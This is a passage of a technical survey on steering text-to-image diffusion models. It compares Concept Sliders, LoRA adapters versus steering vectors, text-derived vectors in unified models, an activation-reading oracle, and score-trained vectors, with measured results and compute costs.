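Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, let the diffusion model supervise itself. For a general concept c, such as "person", the user supplies a positive phrase c₊ ("old person") and a negative phrase c₋ ("young person"). Training then adjusts a small adapter until the model's prediction for c matches a combination of the frozen model's predictions:

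ε*(xₜ, t, c) ≈ ε(xₜ, t, c) + η (ε(xₜ, t, c₊) − ε(xₜ, t, c₋))

Here ε* is the prediction with the adapter and η sets the size of the push. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides. In terms of probabilities, the target is

p*(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · [p(c₊ | x) / p(c₋ | x)]^η

This has the same weakness as sign-flipped guidance. At η = 1, an image rated 99.9% old and 0.1% young gets about ten times the factor of one rated 99% old and 1% young, although both clearly show an old person.

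The adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights:

W = W₀ + αBA

For a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, W₀ has about 1.6 million entries, while B and A together have 10,240 at rank 4. The user sets the strength by changing α at generation time, and a negative α makes the person younger.

A single pair of phrases can change more than age. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add attributes that should stay fixed, such as race, to both phrases and sum the differences over all the attributes. This resembles the earlier remedy of computing the smile direction separately for women and men. Gandikota's team tested the age slider on 2,500 images, with the results below. A larger CLIP change means a stronger edit, and a smaller LPIPS distance means less of the picture changed.

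| Version | CLIP change | LPIPS | Share with changed race or gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without fixed attributes | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Both parts help, but someone still has to foresee which attributes need protection, as with RASteer's list. Gandikota and colleagues would prefer to choose them automatically.

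They also keep the adapter off at the start of sampling so that the original model determines the composition. Switching it on after roughly the first 15% to 25% of the noise schedule gave the best compromise between a strong edit and a stable picture.

Prompt-to-Prompt, an earlier method that edits cross-attention, changed age much less than the slider did (CLIP change of 1.10) and altered more of the image (LPIPS of 0.15). For "rusty", the two methods had nearly the same effect, but LPIPS was 0.09 for the slider and 0.25 for Prompt-to-Prompt.

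A more informative comparison adds guidance from "old person" during sampling, with no adapter. This reached a CLIP change of 3.14 and an LPIPS of 0.13, which suggests that much of the effect doesn't depend on training. But the guidance version lacked the slider's negative phrase and fixed attributes, which may explain part of the slider's advantage. *FreeSliders* (2025) offers sliders without training, for audio and video as well as images.

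The phrases can also describe quality. In human ratings, a slider towards "realistic hands, five fingers" and away from "poorly drawn hands" reduced the share of SDXL images with distorted hands from 62% to 22%. A general "repair" slider made images look more realistic in 80% of comparisons. FID improved when the repair slider moved towards more distortion, which is another reason not to rely on FID alone.

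### Sliders for concepts that are hard to put into words

For eye size or the shape of an eyebrow, Gandikota and colleagues replace the phrases with a few before-and-after images. The adapter learns to denoise the "after" image when its strength is positive and the "before" image when it is negative:

L = ‖ε₋(xₜ^before, t) − ε‖² + ‖ε₊(xₜ^after, t) − ε‖²

Here ε₊ and ε₋ are the predictions with the adapter at positive and negative strength, and ε is the added noise. Because the same adapter makes both predictions, with opposite signs, it learns how the images differ rather than who is in them. An eye-size slider enlarged eyes by 175%, close to the 184% difference in its training pairs, with an LPIPS of 0.06. Textual inversion changed the picture much more, with an LPIPS of 0.21.

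Another generator can supply the image pairs for training a slider. StyleGAN, an older kind of image model, has single neurons that control features such as cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. Changing one neuron produces two faces that differ mainly in that feature, and training a slider on these pairs transfers the control to Stable Diffusion. The examples look convincing, but Gandikota and colleagues report no measurements for them.

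### How an adapter differs from a vector

A Concept Slider is easy to switch on and off, but it changes the network's weights, so it isn't steering in the strict sense. The two are closely related, though. With a LoRA of rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the LoRA adds α⟨a, z⟩b to the layer's output for an input z. Meral and colleagues point out that this term is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

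Suppose a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and α = 1. A token with z = (3, 5) receives (0, 3), while one with z = (0, 5) receives nothing. An ordinary steering vector would add the same vector to both. CASteer is between these two approaches because it uses a fixed direction but calculates how much of it to subtract from each patch.

Meral and colleagues tested whether this dependence on the input helps. They fitted LoRAs to the same tuned models, using as many parameters as their steering vectors had. They found no reliable difference on the image models, but LoRAs did better when the tuned model had learned a new subject from a few pictures. For six fictional people, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness. A fixed vector may therefore be enough for something the model can already draw, but an adapter is the better choice for something new.

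### Text vectors applied to image tokens

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a vector computed entirely from sentences can steer images. They used three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which write text and draw images with the same weights. Their eight concepts were emotion, age, cleanliness, chaos, size, distance, left-right position and colour. The test works as follows:

1. Put 100 subjects into a pair of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Record the activation of the last word in each layer, subtract, average and scale the result to length 1. This is the text vector.
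2. Do the same with 100 pairs of images, averaging the activations over all tokens of each image. This is the image vector.
3. Have the model draw 20 neutral scenes. Add one of the two vectors to every image token in a few consecutive layers, at a range of strengths.
4. Show a language model that accepts images the steered and unsteered versions, and ask which one looks happier, for example.

The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the strengths. Recovery is the text vector's score divided by the image vector's. The judge agreed reasonably well with human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

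| Model | Image vectors' score, middle layers | Average recovery by text vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UniAR | 0.83 | 84% |
| Emu3.5 | 0.44 | 110% |
| Liquid | 0.43 | 120% |

The figures above 100% reflect weak image vectors more than strong text vectors. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough score for the text vectors, about 0.70 in UniAR and 0.5 in the other two models. Text vectors are still the better choice in Emu3.5 and Liquid, and they take less work to make.

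Recovery, averaged over models and layers, was at least 93% for seven of the concepts but 8% for left-right position. Even image vectors moved objects left or right only in UniAR, and the effect was moderate. The recipe is poorly suited to position because it averages over all places in the image and then adds the same vector everywhere.

Text vectors can work even though the models' representations of text and images are far apart. Halfway through UniAR, the average representation of happy images is over ten times as far from that of happy sentences as from that of sad images. Suppose happy and sad images sit at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and happy and sad sentences at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). A happy image is then 2 units from a sad image and 20 from a happy sentence, but subtracting sad from happy gives (0, 2) for both images and sentences, because the gap between text and images cancels.

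The real vectors are only partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 for emotion and around zero for size and distance. Alignment is also an unreliable guide to steering, because across all three models it correlated only moderately with how well vectors transferred.

Text vectors can also change images in unexpected ways. A vector from English to French sentences gave images an ornate, historical look and made people appear more feminine. A vector between formal and colloquial language changed clothing and interior design.

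All three models generate images token by token, so these results don't yet show that the method works in diffusion models. A typical diffusion model has a separate text encoder and image network, and a vector from one has no obvious meaning in the other. Zeng and colleagues mention a related study of BAGEL, a model with separate weights and training objectives for text and images. Text vectors also steered images in that study, but both kinds of vector came from text inputs.

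### A language model that reads activations

Yamamoto and colleagues built a translator from activations to words for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) is a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that answers questions about an image while the diffusion model is still generating it. They trained it in three steps:

1. Generate 500,000 images, each from its own prompt, and save activations partway through.
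2. Have GPT-5.6 Luna write about five questions and answers for each image. Some concern details in the prompt, and others concern details that the model chose itself, such as the colour of a coat.
3. Compress the activations of the 1,024 image patches into 64 vectors and feed these to Llama along with a question. Train the compressing network and a LoRA on Llama to produce the right answer.

At step 6 of 28, the oracle correctly answered 66.6% of questions about details missing from the prompt. A vision-language model given the denoised estimate from the same step answered 43.5% correctly, and the oracle without activations answered 35.9% correctly. So about a third of the answers are easy to guess, but the activations clearly add information.

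To steer towards a pencil sketch, one asks the oracle what medium the image is made in and rewards the answer "Pencil" over "Photography". The oracle is differentiable, so this preference can train a LoRA on the diffusion model:

L = average of log(1 + e^(ℓ⁻ − ℓ⁺))

Here ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ are the average log-probabilities per token that the oracle gives to the wanted and unwanted answers. The loss is 1.70 if ℓ⁻ is higher by 1.5, and 0.05 if ℓ⁺ is higher by 3. A second term keeps the answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to those for the original model. Each concept needs three questions and 50 prompts.

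### Comparison at equal image change

Yamamoto and colleagues trained adapters for four art styles, sepia tones, minimal compositions, golden-hour light and rain. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna detected the target attribute under three limits on the average DreamSim distance. As a control, the vision-language model answered the same questions from the denoised estimate instead of the activations.

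| Source of supervision | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 | Limit 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-language model | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Activation oracle | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The oracle has a large advantage when the picture is allowed to change only a little, but at the loosest limit it leads by only about 14 of 256 images. Results also vary by attribute. At the tightest limit, the oracle produced watercolours 84% of the time, compared with 19% for Concept Sliders, but Concept Sliders did better on minimal compositions (44% against 31%).

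The setup may have put Concept Sliders at a disadvantage under the tightest limit. Yamamoto and colleagues kept the slider on at every step, whereas Gandikota and colleagues leave it off at first to preserve the composition. The oracle's adapter was also on throughout, so a later start might help it too. Yamamoto and colleagues also tried only four slider strengths, compared with six for the oracle. For pencil sketches, no slider strength under the limit improved on the unsteered model, so the slider scored zero. Trying more closely spaced strengths might narrow the gap.

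Each attribute had only 32 test prompts, which were also used to choose the steering strength, and no human checked the judge's answers on the steered images. All eight tests added something to the picture, so how well the oracle suppresses concepts is unknown. Nudity could be especially difficult to suppress, because Yamamoto and colleagues removed many explicit prompts from the training data, so the oracle was probably trained on few such images.

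The oracle can also help decide which parts of the network to steer. Yamamoto and colleagues used its gradients to score 1,375 parts, mostly attention heads, by their influence on an answer. They then limited the adapter to the top eight parts for each of four attributes, such as the colour of a door. This produced the intended change in 34.4% of images on average, compared with 8.1% for eight random parts.

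### Directions from a score

Meral and colleagues trained the vectors in the first section to imitate an already tuned model. In a second experiment, they trained vectors directly on a score. The vectors start at zero, and training repeatedly generates images, scores them and adjusts the vectors to make high-scoring images more likely. This doesn't require the scorer's gradient, and all the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium stay frozen.

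These vectors slightly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on the weights, reaching 104.6% of its gain for legible text and 103.6% for a score that predicts human preferences. In a study with 25 people, the steered images won 65% and 62% of comparisons with the original model's images, and did about as well as the tuned models' images.

Both experiments show that a numerical score can be used to find a useful direction without example images or contrasting phrases. In principle, the score could come from a detector for nudity or an art style, but Meral and colleagues didn't test this. Their scores measure legible text, human preference and correct composition, which are broader than a single named concept.

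Training on a score also reinforces unintended changes that raise it. The vectors that imitate the preference-tuned model reduced the variation in colour to 54% of the original model's and the variety among images for the same prompt to 52%. The tuned model has nearly the same side effects. A direction trained on a concept detector could similarly pick up whatever the detector associates with the concept, or raise the detector's score without producing the concept.

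### The cost of each new concept

| Method | One-time preparation | Work for each concept | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept Sliders | None | 1,000 training rounds, in the version by Yamamoto and colleagues | Weight adapter |
| Text vectors in shared-weight models | None | 100 pairs of sentences and 200 forward passes | Fixed vectors |
| Activation oracle | 500,000 images and 8.5 to 9 days of training on one A100 | About 18 minutes on one A100 | Weight adapter |
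| Vectors trained on a score | A suitable scorer | 123 to 183 hours of B200 time | Fixed vectors |

Training the oracle takes as long as training about 700 of its adapters. Generating its training images takes another 28 million network passes, and GPT-5.6 Luna has to write 2.5 million questions and answers. This makes little sense for someone who wants a few styles, but it could be worthwhile if many people used the same oracle. They would all have to use the same diffusion model too, since Yamamoto and colleagues trained and tested the oracle on only one.

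Text vectors take by far the least compute, but only the shared-weight models have been shown to support them. For a diffusion model, the closest equivalent is to run prompt pairs through the model itself, as CASteer and SHIFT do. Training on a score takes the most compute per concept, and is worth considering mainly when someone can score the result automatically but can't describe it in a prompt. If a tuned model already exists, copying it into vectors takes much less compute than training on a score, at 7 to 9 hours of H100 time for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.
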